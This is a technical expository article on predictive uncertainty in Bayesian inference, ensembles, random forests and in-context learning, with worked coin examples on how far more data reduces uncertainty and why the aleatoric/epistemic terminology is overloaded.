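# Predictive uncertainty in Bayesian inference, deep ensembles, random forests and in-context learning, and how far more data reduces it

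## Predictive distributions and what it means to reduce uncertainty

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a statistical or machine-learning method assigns to an unseen outcome, given the data so far. After ten tosses of a coin, it might give heads a probability of 0.7 on the next toss. After a few thousand patient records, it might give a probability of 0.2 that a new patient's tumour is malignant. Any procedure that maps a dataset to such probabilities is an updating method, because adding data yields a new distribution. Predictive uncertainty is, loosely, how far the distribution leaves the outcome open. People who collect data usually hope to reduce it, but whether they can expect to depends partly on the method. Bayesian inference, deep ensembles, random forests and in-context learning are all widely used and work in quite different ways.

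Bayesian inference starts from a model with unknown parameters, such as the bias of a coin, and a prior, which gives each parameter value a probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies each value's prior probability by the probability of the data under that value, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. The predictive distribution averages the predictions under all the parameter values, weighting each by its posterior probability.

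A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks make somewhat different predictions, and the average of these predictions is the predictive distribution. To add new data, the practitioner retrains the networks, so the result depends on chance as well as on the data.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data with random choices of feature. A tree tests a case's features one after another to sort it into a "leaf" of similar training cases. The tree then estimates class probabilities from the class frequencies in that leaf. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2020) uses the estimate $(k+1)/(n+K)$ for a class with $k$ of the $n$ cases in a leaf, where $K$ is the number of classes. In a two-class problem,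 if all three cases in a leaf belong to one class, that class gets probability 0.8 rather than 1.

A model that learns in context predicts from examples in its input, without changing its weights. Large language models do this with examples in a prompt, and TabPFN, a network trained on many synthetic datasets, does it with whole tables. Adding observations to the input updates the predictions. In the tests of *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), for example, a language model receives observations one after another and must output probabilities for the competing hypotheses.

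One definition of uncertainty, taken from decision theory, covers all four methods. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) applies it to machine learning.

### Uncertainty as the loss of the best action

Suppose someone must choose an action $a$ before learning the outcome $z$, and a loss function $\ell(a,z)$ gives the cost of each combination. Write $p_n(z)$ for the predictive distribution after $n$ observations. The best action is the one with the lowest average loss under $p_n$, and that lowest average loss is the predictive uncertainty:

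$$h[p_n] = \min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{p_n(z)}[\ell(a,z)].$$

Familiar measures drop out of this once the loss is on the table. Let the action be a single number and the loss the squared error. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-z)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(z) + (a-\mathbb{E}[z])^2,$$

and the second term vanishes when $a$ is the mean, so the uncertainty is the variance. For a coin with probability 0.7 of heads (heads counting as 1) that is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$.

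Now let the action be a whole probability distribution, with a loss of $-\log a(z)$, which is large when the outcome that occurs had a low probability. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log a(z)] = H[p_n] + \mathrm{KL}(p_n \,\|\, a),$$

where $H$ is Shannon's entropy, $-\sum_z p_n(z)\log p_n(z)$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero only when they agree. The best report is therefore $p_n$ itself, and the uncertainty is its entropy: 0.611 for the same coin, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all that matters is a right or wrong guess, the best action is to call heads and the uncertainty is 0.3, the chance of being wrong.

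The idea is much older than its use in machine learning. Morris DeGroot proposed it in 1962, and Neiswanger, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, revived it as a family of entropies, one for each loss and set of actions. All of them are concave, which means that a mixture of two distributions is at least as uncertain as the two are on average. The proof that exact Bayesian updating reduces uncertainty on average relies on this property. Under this approach, there is no need to choose between variance and entropy as the true measure of uncertainty, because they correspond to different decisions. But one has to specify the decision, and Bickford Smith and colleagues grant that the right loss can be hard to know in practice.

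### From one batch of data to an expectation

When $m$ new observations arrive and the method updates on them, the uncertainty reduction is $h[p_n] - h[p_{n+m}]$. This can be negative. For example, if a test result lowers a doctor's probability for a diagnosis from 0.9 to 0.6, the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.673 nats. The increase need not be a mistake, because surprising evidence can justify being less sure.

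A single surprising batch says little about whether collecting data is worthwhile, so the definition averages over the batches that might have arrived:

$$\mathrm{EUR}(\pi,m) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,h[p_n] - h[p_{n+m}]\,\big].$$

The average is over data from the true generating process. The acquisition policy $\pi$ is the set of choices that steer this process, such as which patients to test. Updating can also involve chance, so Bickford Smith and colleagues count the random seed of a training run as part of the incoming data and average over it too. The definition requires no parameters, prior or Bayes' rule, so it applies to random forests and in-context learning as well as to Bayesian posteriors.

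Letting $m$ grow without limit splits the present uncertainty in two:

$$h[p_n] = \underbrace{h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

The first part is what unlimited data would remove on average, and the second is what would remain. In a particular case, the reducible part can be negative. For example, if the early tosses of a fair coin happen to lean towards heads, a method may be overconfident and put 0.7 on heads, which gives an entropy of 0.611 nats. Unlimited tosses will bring the prediction to 0.5, where the entropy is 0.693 nats, so the reducible part is −0.082 nats.

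Calculating that figure required knowing that the coin was fair, which someone using the method would not know. In practice, people replace data from the real process with data simulated from the model, and often replace the real update (retraining an ensemble thousands of times, say) with one that needs less computation. Both substitutions are likely to distort the estimate more as the amount of future data grows. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the reduction in uncertainty from a finite batch of data, and giving less weight to the split in the infinite limit, which is well defined but mostly can't be determined in practice.

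### Three choices behind the number

An expected reduction has no value until someone has settled on a loss, an updating method and a way of gathering data.

How much a new piece of information reduces uncertainty depends on the loss used to measure it. Suppose the probability of an illness is 0.7, and a test will raise it to 0.9 a third of the time and lower it to 0.6 otherwise, which still averages 0.7. Expected entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.557 nats, and expected variance from 0.21 to 0.19. But a doctor who only has to say whether the patient is ill will say yes after either result and be wrong 30% of the time, the same as without the test, so the test does not reduce uncertainty under zero-one loss.

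Even with the same data and loss, how much uncertainty is reducible can depend on the updating method. Suppose a sequence of tosses strictly alternates between heads and tails. A method that only counts frequencies settles at a probability of one half, so its entropy stays at 0.693 nats per toss however long the sequence. A method that also uses the previous toss soon predicts the next one almost perfectly. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can find structure in what a simpler one has to treat as noise.

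The way of gathering data is the easiest of the three to overlook, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong when it is. A hidden bit $J$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and observations can come from two regions. Labels in region 0 are fair coin flips independent of $J$, while every label in region 1 equals $J$. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1. However many observations are collected from region 0, the predicted probability stays at one half and the entropy at $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats. One observation from region 1 reveals $J$ and removes all the uncertainty. Whether this uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on where the next observation comes from.

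The example is extreme, but a small overlap between the regions helps only slowly. If one observation in ten thousand comes from region 1, a dataset of 300 will contain none of them about 97% of the time. More data of the same kind will eventually work, but Young shows that the amount needed grows in inverse proportion to the share of useful observations. The policy stops mattering in the long run if the Bayesian model contains the true process, updating is exact, and the samples densely cover the range of inputs. Bickford Smith and colleagues call these requirements very strict, and any error in the model or the updating makes the policy matter again.

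"More data" can mean more features as well as more samples. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, further samples reduce ignorance about the relation between features and outcome, while an extra measurement on each patient can reduce uncertainty that looked like pure chance. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that a 2026 paper by Sale and colleagues also makes the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depend on the features available as input.

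### Two words, many quantities

Most of the literature calls the reducible part epistemic, meaning related to knowledge, and the irreducible part aleatoric, meaning related to chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gave the field its standard introduction to the pair. The words usually come attached to a formula. For a model with uncertain parameters $\theta$, the entropy of the prediction splits as

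$$H[p_n(z)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[p_n(z\mid\theta)]\big]}_{\text{``aleatoric''}} + \underbrace{I(z;\theta)}_{\text{``epistemic''}},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that the outcome and the parameters reveal about each other. The same split exists for variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(z\mid\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[z\mid\theta]\big).$$

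Suppose two parameter values are equally probable, one giving heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The average prediction is 0.7, with an entropy of 0.611 nats. The two separate entropies, 0.325 and 0.693, average 0.509, which leaves 0.102 nats for the second term. The same decomposition in variances is $0.21 = 0.17 + 0.04$. If both values had given heads a probability of 0.7, the prediction would have been the same, but the second term would have been zero. In an ensemble, the members stand in for the parameter values, and the second term measures how much they disagree. A single network has no second term, however little data it was trained on, so its uncertainty counts as purely aleatoric under this decomposition, as Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) point out in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*.

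These second terms have a clear meaning in terms of loss. For a Bayesian predictor, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) identifies them with expected regret, which is the average extra loss from acting on the blended prediction instead of the prediction given by the right parameter value. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) builds its measure the same way and extends it to guesses scored only as right or wrong. But current regret about parameters differs from the fall in uncertainty that future data will bring, and "epistemic" is now used for both.

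Bickford Smith and colleagues examined the extent of this overloading, partly by matching sentences from a much-cited 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal to the formulas that would express them. They found that "aleatoric uncertainty" referred to four quantities: the predictive entropy after unlimited data, the entropy of the process that generates the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, and the average entropy in the formula above. The first two can differ, as in the alternating tosses, where the frequency counter ends up with 0.693 nats per toss although the process has no randomness after its first toss. The entropy of the evaluation data can differ too, because those data may come from another source, such as a different hospital. The average entropy is computed from the current posterior, which can be far off when there are few data.

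The term "epistemic uncertainty" has been used for the long-run fall in predictive entropy, the entropy of the parameters, and the mutual information. Parameter entropy is a poor guide to the long-run fall because many settings of a network's weights can produce the same predictions. Mutual information estimates that fall, sometimes badly, and can even rise with more data. Young constructed a case with Gaussian processes (probability distributions over curves) in which mutual information rose from 0.01154 to 0.01446 as the number of training points went from 2 to 32. Total predictive entropy cannot rise on average under exact Bayesian updating, so mutual information became a larger share of the total.

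Young also uses the two-region example to show that two definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. All 0.693 nats are epistemic if epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information, but none are if it is the uncertainty that more training data would remove. One could reply that "reducible" only meant reducible by some kind of data. Young accepts this as a definition but observes that people don't follow it in practice. They test an estimator by checking that its estimates shrink as the training set grows, and they send systems to collect more of the same data wherever the estimates are high. This seems right, and it is a good reason to specify the source of the data in the definition.

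Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought on uncertainty and illustrate their differences with a coin. After training, only two hypotheses remain, that the coin always lands heads and that it never does. Those who measure disagreement between hypotheses find the epistemic uncertainty maximal. Those who count the remaining hypotheses find it close to minimal, and a third group, which uses the density of nearby training data, cannot determine it without further information. The dispute matters much less if the question is how much another toss would lower the expected log loss, because with equal odds on the two hypotheses the toss will remove all 0.693 nats.

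Errors that come from too simple a model are harder to classify. A straight line fitted to a curve leaves an error that no amount of data will remove. Some authors call this error aleatoric for that reason, and others call it epistemic because a better model would remove it. The word "statistical" also means different things in different fields. Machine-learning papers often use it as a synonym for aleatoric, and hence irreducible, which *Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts with physicists' usage. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* uses "statistical" for uncertainty that declines with sample size, and treats the phrase "statistical aleatoric" as incoherent.

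Kirchhof and colleagues also report 2024 experiments in which Mucsányi and colleagues computed both terms of the entropy formula for a range of methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between them. The two terms put cases in nearly the same order, so in practice they gave much the same information. The cause may be poor estimation rather than the concepts themselves, but anyone who uses the terms has to rely on the estimates.

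Kirchhof and colleagues criticize the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" but would keep them, because they are widely used (about one new preprint a day in 2024 had one of them in its title or abstract), convey the rough intention behind a method, and remain useful for choosing which examples to label. In a companion essay, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts), they ask only that each use come with a definition. An older view from engineering, due to Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, is that modellers use the labels to state which uncertainties they intend to reduce. Gruber, Schenk, Schierholz and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, where they observe that reducibility depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge.

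Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) offer a more ambitious defence in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. They start from a loss, average it over outcomes drawn from the model, and show that the competing measures are terms of the result, with one pair for each loss. On this view the measures don't conflict, because they measure different quantities. The argument explains why there are so many formulas, but it doesn't make any of them a forecast of how the next thousand observations will change the uncertainty. For that purpose the expected reduction, with its three choices stated, is the safer quantity.

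### Uncertainty, error and noise

Everything so far concerns a distribution judged by its own lights. Predictive uncertainty is the loss to expect if the predictive distribution is correct, and nothing in the calculation tests whether it is. To find the actual loss one needs outcomes from a reference distribution $q$, such as later tosses of the real coin. Under log loss the result is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log p_n(z)]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_n)}_{\text{mismatch}} + \underbrace{H[q]}_{\text{noise}}.$$

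The textbook counterpart for squared error is that mean squared error equals squared bias plus the variance of the data. Neither equation contains the predictive uncertainty $h[p_n]$. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that one can read $h[p_n]$ as an estimate of the error if the model is meant to match the reference distribution, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate.

The predictive variance can be much higher than the expected squared error. For example, they fit a Gaussian process to two points on the S-shaped curve $\tanh x$, at $x=-2$ and $x=2$, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Halfway between the points, the predictive variance under their settings works out at about 0.97. The prediction there is exactly right, by symmetry, so the expected squared error is only the noise variance, 0.01.

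The opposite mistake, treating lower entropy as proof of better predictions, is more dangerous. Suppose a method gives a fair coin a 0.6 probability of heads, then raises it to 0.99 after a faulty update. The entropy of its prediction falls from 0.673 to 0.056 nats, but its expected log loss on real tosses rises from 0.714 to 2.308. The entropy of the coin itself stays at 0.693. Only a check against real tosses would distinguish this update from a good one.

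## Exact Bayesian updating, worked through on a coin

For a coin of unknown bias, every quantity defined so far can be computed exactly. Write $\theta$ for the probability of heads. A uniform prior gives all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 the same density. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, Bayes' rule yields a density proportional to $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, which is the Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. Updating a $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ distribution on further flips only requires adding one to $a$ for each head and one to $b$ for each tail. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$ and its variance is $ab/[(a+b)^2(a+b+1)]$.

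Seven heads in ten flips lead to $\mathrm{Beta}(8,4)$. The predicted probability of heads on the next flip is the mean, $8/12 = 0.667$, which the prior has pulled slightly from the observed 0.7 towards one half. Under squared error the predictive uncertainty is $0.667 \times 0.333 = 0.2222$, and it splits as

$$\underbrace{0.2222}_{\mathrm{Var}(z)} = \underbrace{0.2051}_{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]} + \underbrace{0.0171}_{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}.$$

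Unlimited flips would reveal $\theta$, but the next flip would still have a variance of $\theta(1-\theta)$. The irreducible part is the average of this variance over the posterior, 0.2051. The reducible part is only 0.0171, about 8% of the total.

### One more flip

| Next flip | Posterior | Probability of heads | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | Beta(8,4) | 0.667 | 0.2222 |
| heads | Beta(9,4) | 0.692 | 0.2130 |
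| tails | Beta(8,5) | 0.615 | 0.2367 |

The uncertainty falls to 0.2130 after a head and rises to 0.2367 after a tail. Since heads has probability 2/3 under the model, the average after one flip is $\tfrac23 \times 0.2130 + \tfrac13 \times 0.2367 = 0.2209$, a fall of 0.0013, or one thirteenth of the reducible part. On average, $m$ further flips remove a share $m/(m+12)$ of the reducible part, so 12 flips remove half of it and 108 remove 90%.

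Now suppose the coin is actually fair. Averaged over heads and tails, which are equally likely, the variance after one more flip is 0.2249. This is an increase of 0.0026, twice the decrease that the model implied. With unlimited flips the variance reaches 0.25, so the true reducible part is −0.0278 rather than 0.0171.

The calculation is correct. A fair coin gives exactly seven heads in ten flips about 12% of the time, and anyone who sees that result should lean towards heads. The figure of 0.2209 is an average over a population of coins. If a mint makes coins with every bias equally common, the coins that show seven heads in their first ten flips have biases that follow $\mathrm{Beta}(8,4)$. After one more flip each, their predictive variances average 0.2209. But for any of these coins with a bias below 0.611, the next flip raises the predictive variance on average, and the posterior gives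 such biases a probability of 32%.

### Why expected uncertainty cannot rise under the model

The fall from 0.2222 to 0.2209 is an instance of a general theorem, which holds for every loss function and needs only two facts.

One is that loss-based uncertainty is concave. For a fixed action $a$, the expected loss $L(p,a) = \sum_z p(z)\,\ell(a,z)$ is linear in $p$, a property that Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove for outcome spaces of any size. The uncertainty $h[p]$ is the smallest of these expected losses, so for a mixture of two distributions $p$ and $q$,

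$$h[\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q] = \min_a \{\lambda L(p,a) + (1-\lambda)L(q,a)\} \ge \lambda\, h[p] + (1-\lambda)\, h[q].$$

The inequality holds because choosing a separate action for $p$ and for $q$ can never cost more than using one compromise for both.

The other is the martingale property, which means that the next prediction, averaged over the data the model itself predicts, equals the current one. A Bayesian who expected to be more confident of heads after the next flip would already have reason to be more confident now. For exact conditioning, the property follows from the law of total probability. With the coin, $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac{9}{13} + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac{8}{13} = \tfrac23$.

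Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h[p_{n+m}]\big] \le h\big[\mathbb{E}[p_{n+m}]\big] = h[p_n].$$

Both expectations are over data drawn from the model's own predictive distribution. If the data come from the real, fair coin instead, the theorem doesn't apply and the last equality fails, because $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac{9}{13} + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{8}{13} = 0.654$, not 0.667.

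The theorem gives only the direction of the change. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) address its size in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, where they show that the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected amount of information, provided both measures come from the same decision problem. The measure of information that matches variance is the squared change in the prediction, and the one that matches entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old belief to the new one. The coin's prediction rises by 0.0256 with probability 2/3 or falls by 0.0513 with probability 1/3, so the mean squared change is 0.0013, which equals the fall computed above. Frankel and Kamenica also prove that the unsquared distance between two beliefs is not the value of information in any decision problem.

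Under zero-one loss, the fall in expected loss can be zero, as it was for the doctor's test. Even four tails in a row would only lower the coin's predicted probability of heads to one half, where heads is still as good a guess as tails. Seeing four or fewer flips therefore has no value to someone who only wants to guess the next one.

One source of data can be better than another for every loss function. The QuantEcon lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* attributes to DeGroot the criterion that one source is better than another if it lowers expected uncertainty at least as much under every concave measure of uncertainty. By David Blackwell's theorem, this is true exactly when adding noise to the better source can imitate the worse one. Seeing a coin flip is therefore always at least as useful as hearing the result from a witness who misreports one flip in ten.

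The martingale property is easy to lose by accident. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) proves it for a single fixed prior and notes that it can fail if the prior changes with the sample size. Suppose a cautious forecaster always uses a $\mathrm{Beta}(n/2, n/2)$ prior after $n$ flips, which puts the prediction halfway between the observed frequency and one half. After seven heads in ten, the prediction is 0.6 and the variance is 0.24. One more flip moves the prediction to 0.614 or 0.568, which averages 0.595 under the forecaster's own probabilities, and the expected variance rises to 0.2404. Each prediction is a legitimate Bayesian one, but the prior changes between flips, so the sequence is not Bayesian updating and the martingale guarantee no longer applies.

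### The companion result for mutual information

The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between outcome and parameters, is $0.6365 - 0.5969 = 0.0397$ nats for the coin. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) introduced the idea of scoring an experiment by the information it is expected to give about parameters. Machine learning researchers now call this mutual information the BALD score, for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement", because they use it to choose which examples to label.

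Jensen's inequality does not settle whether this quantity also falls on average, because it is a difference between two terms. A proof appears in Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*. Let $Y$ be the outcome to predict, $Y'$ a new observation and $\Theta$ the parameters, all given the data so far. The information that $Y$ shares with the pair $(\Theta, Y')$ can be added up in either order:

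$$I(Y;\Theta) + I(Y;Y'\mid\Theta) = I(Y;Y') + I(Y;\Theta\mid Y').$$

If outcomes are independent once the parameters are given, $I(Y;Y'\mid\Theta)$ is zero, and rearranging leaves

$$I(Y;\Theta) - I(Y;\Theta\mid Y') = I(Y;Y') \ge 0.$$

The expected fall in mutual information is therefore the information that one outcome gives about another. For the coin, mutual information falls from 0.0397 nats to 0.0367 after a head or 0.0369 after a tail, an average fall of 0.0029. Predictive entropy falls by the same 0.0029 on average. The term people call aleatoric stays the same on average, because it is the posterior mean of a fixed function of $\theta$, and posterior means are martingales.

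Like variance, mutual information can rise after a particular observation. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, and we give the first value a probability of 0.9. The mutual information is then 0.146 nats. A single tail makes the two values equally probable and raises the mutual information to 0.368 nats. A head is far more likely and would lower it to 0.021 nats.

Even the average mutual information can rise if $Y$ and the new observation $Y'$ are not conditionally independent given the parameter $\Theta$. For example, suppose $\Theta$ and a hidden switch are independent fair bits, $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and $Y'$ reveals the switch. Before $Y'$ is observed, $Y$ and $\Theta$ have zero mutual information. Once the switch is known, $Y$ determines $\Theta$, and their mutual information is 0.693 nats. The increase that Young constructed with Gaussian processes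 must also fall outside the theorem's conditions.

### Exchangeability, and where the prior comes from

The analysis so far began with a prior over the coin's bias. Bruno de Finetti thought this was the wrong place to start, because we observe only flips and never the bias. He started instead from the judgement that the flips are exchangeable, which means that the joint probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of the flips. Under the uniform prior, for example, every ordering of seven heads and three tails has probability $1/1320$.

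De Finetti's representation theorem shows that this judgement already contains a prior. If an unlimited sequence of flips is exchangeable, then some distribution $\Pi$ over biases satisfies

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\Pi(\theta)$$

for every $n$, where $k$ counts the heads. Anyone whose predictions are exchangeable is therefore predicting as a Bayesian would, with or without knowing the prior. As Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) stress in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, the martingale property is a necessary condition for exchangeability, which is why they could use it to test language models.

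The prediction for the next flip does not identify $\Pi$, however, and *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) works out what information is missing. The probability of two tails in a row is $\mathbb{E}[(1-\theta)^2]$, which depends on the posterior variance as well as the mean, and the probabilities of longer runs depend on higher moments. Under a $\mathrm{Beta}(8,4)$ posterior, the probability of two tails is 0.128. Someone certain that the bias was 0.667 would also give heads on the next flip a probability of 0.667, but would give two tails a probability of only 0.111. The difference, 0.0171, is exactly the reducible variance. Reducible uncertainty therefore affects only predictions about several outcomes together.

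### Forward sampling

One way to measure that trace is to simulate future flips from the model. We draw a flip from the predictive distribution, add it to the data, update, and repeat. The prediction varies at first and then settles, because each new flip has less weight than the last. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that under mild conditions the posterior mean converges along such a sequence, and that its limit has the same distribution as the parameter. If we start from seven heads in ten flips and repeat the simulation many times, the limits therefore follow $\mathrm{Beta}(8,4)$, which has a variance of 0.0171. After 1,000 simulated flips, the variance of the predictions across simulations is already about 99% of that value.

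In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) illustrate the result with a normal distribution of unknown mean and known variance 1. They drew ten observations with a true mean of 2 and used a standard normal prior, which gave a posterior mean of 1.84 and a posterior variance of $1/11$. They then repeatedly simulated 1,000 further observations and recorded the final posterior mean each time. The distribution of these final means was very close to the exact posterior.

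They take this as an account of what parameter uncertainty is. A person who had seen the whole population would know its mean, so uncertainty about the mean is uncertainty about the observations still missing. This view also suggests a way to do without priors. One can take any rule that turns data into a predictive distribution, use it to sample the missing observations, and compute the quantity of interest on each completed dataset. Fong and colleagues call the distribution of the results the martingale posterior. If the rule is an exact Bayesian one and the quantity is the model's own parameter, the procedure returns the ordinary posterior.

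The simplest such rule predicts the observed frequency, here 0.7. It has no parameter or prior and returns a single number, so the usual decomposition would count all of its uncertainty, $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, as aleatoric. Under forward sampling, part of it is reducible. Drawing a flip from the observed frequency and adding it to the record is the same as drawing a ball from an urn of seven red and three white balls and returning it with another of its colour. In this process, known as Pólya's urn, the long-run proportion of red follows $\mathrm{Beta}(7,3)$, with mean 0.7 and variance 0.0191. The 0.21 thus splits into 0.1909 irreducible and 0.0191 reducible, close to the split under the uniform prior.

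The updating between draws is essential. Efron's bootstrap, the standard resampling method of frequentist statistics, draws ten flips from the same frequency of 0.7 without revising it. The resampled frequency has a variance of 0.021, which happens to be similar, but all of that variance comes from stopping at ten flips. If the resampling continued forever without updating, the frequency would converge to 0.7 every time, so there would appear to be no reducible uncertainty.

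Draper and Guo (2023), in *Contribution to the discussion of "Martingale posterior distributions"*, point out that the urn rule corresponds to a Dirichlet process prior, a prior over whole distributions, in the limit as the weight on the prior shrinks to zero. For a coin, the limiting prior has a density proportional to $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$. Its total mass is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, but the posterior is one as soon as the data contain a head and a tail.

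Until then the rule is unreliable. Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues (2026) show in *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference* that applying it from the first observation on makes every later outcome equal to the first. After three heads and no tails, it gives heads a probability of 1, so forward sampling never produces a tail. The uniform prior corrects this by adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the count, which matters less as the data grow. The two rules therefore make nearly the same predictions on any long record, even though they describe very different processes for generating flips from the start.

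Dreassi and colleagues trace such trouble to two readings of a predictive rule, which can be a complete description of how the data arise or a running estimate of some unknown distribution. The observed frequency is a good estimate but a terrible description. They think forward sampling calls for reading the rule as a complete description, but find the original paper unclear on this. The two averages for the coin differ because of the same ambiguity. The average is 0.2209 if the next flip is drawn from the predictive distribution, and 0.2249 if it comes from the fair coin which that distribution estimates.

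### How much the martingale property buys

Fong and colleagues require a predictive rule's predictions to converge under forward sampling, and the average of their limits to equal the present prediction. The martingale property guarantees both. It is weaker than exchangeability, so it allows rules that cannot be derived from any prior, and some of these rules give strange results.

Dreassi and colleagues mention a rule that weights recent observations more heavily. Suppose the new prediction is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the flip was heads. From 0.7 it moves to 0.73 with probability 0.7 or to 0.63 with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.7, so the rule is a martingale and Jensen's inequality applies. But every flip moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the outcome, however many flips came before, so a simulated sequence can only settle down by becoming all heads or all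 tails. Seventy per cent of the simulated futures end at 1 and the rest at 0, so the entire variance of 0.21 counts as reducible under the martingale posterior. On a real fair coin, the same rule never settles, and its predictive variance averages 0.237 in the long run. The martingale property guarantees only that the prediction stays the same on average in the rule's own simulations.

It isn't strictly required either. In *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, Battiston and Cappello (2025) let the average prediction drift a little at each step and prove that the predictions still converge if the expected total drift is finite. Kernel density estimates, which place a small bump of probability on each data point, can meet this condition. A classical coin rule also meets it, using a $\mathrm{Beta}(\sqrt n/2, \sqrt n/2)$ prior to guard against the worst case under squared error.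 After seven heads in ten flips, this rule predicts 0.652 and its next prediction averages 0.650. The drift shrinks fast enough for the total to be finite. The cautious forecaster with the $\mathrm{Beta}(n/2,n/2)$ prior has a finite expected total drift too, but its predictions converge to one half in every simulated future, whatever the first ten flips were. The average limit is therefore one half instead of the present prediction of 0.6, and forward sampling gives a reducible uncertainty of zero.

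In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) argue that even these relaxed conditions are stricter than necessary, and that one can judge a rule empirically, by whether its simulated paths settle and its intervals cover the true value. But passing these checks does not prove that expected uncertainty cannot rise.

### The BALD score as an estimate of the long-run fall

Unlimited flips would reveal the coin's bias, so the BALD score is also the fall in entropy that they would bring, averaged over the posterior. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that, under conditions that make the posterior converge to a single parameter value, the score is the estimate of this long-run fall with the lowest expected squared error, given the model's beliefs. The estimate can still be poor if no better one is available.

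To measure the error, Bickford Smith and colleagues chose two problems where exact updating is possible and the model is sure to converge to the truth. They fitted a model with a Beta prior to flips of a fair coin, and a normal model with unknown mean and variance to data from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. For datasets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, they averaged the squared gap between the BALD score and the true long-run fall in uncertainty over 50 random seeds. The match was poor for small datasets and improved as the predictive distribution approached the real one. Since inference was exact, all of the error came from simulating future data with a model that had not yet seen enough data.

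They also compared the score with a more modest target, the information that a single real observation would give about the parameters on average. The score tracked this target much better. The following values, in nats, for a fair coin and a uniform prior show why.

| Data so far | BALD score | True one-step information about the bias | True long-run fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 1 flip | 0.137 | 0.085 | −0.057 |
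| 5 heads in 10 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.040 | 0.029 | −0.057 |
| 55 heads in 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 | −0.005 |

Five heads in ten flips and seven in ten give almost the same score, but in the long run the entropy will stay the same after five heads and rise by 0.057 after seven. For a fair coin, the score always overestimates the long-run fall in entropy. Mutual information is positive as long as the bias is uncertain, but the true fall is at most zero because a prediction of one half has the highest possible entropy. The fair coin is the least favourable choice in this respect, and the long-run fall would often be positive for a heavily biased coin. The sign of the error is specific to this example, although its cause is general.

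Bickford Smith and colleagues don't claim that the better match with one-step information holds everywhere. That match would explain why the score is useful for the short-horizon decision of what to label next. The score has also done badly elsewhere as a forecast of how far uncertainty will eventually fall. They observe that in two earlier studies with small datasets, it would have been more accurate to assume that all the predictive entropy would disappear.

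### When the model is wrong

The fair coin's flips were misleading by chance, but the model was correct because its uniform prior covers a bias of 0.5, so more flips correct the error. If a model is misspecified, none of its parameter values matches the real process, and more data cannot fix that.

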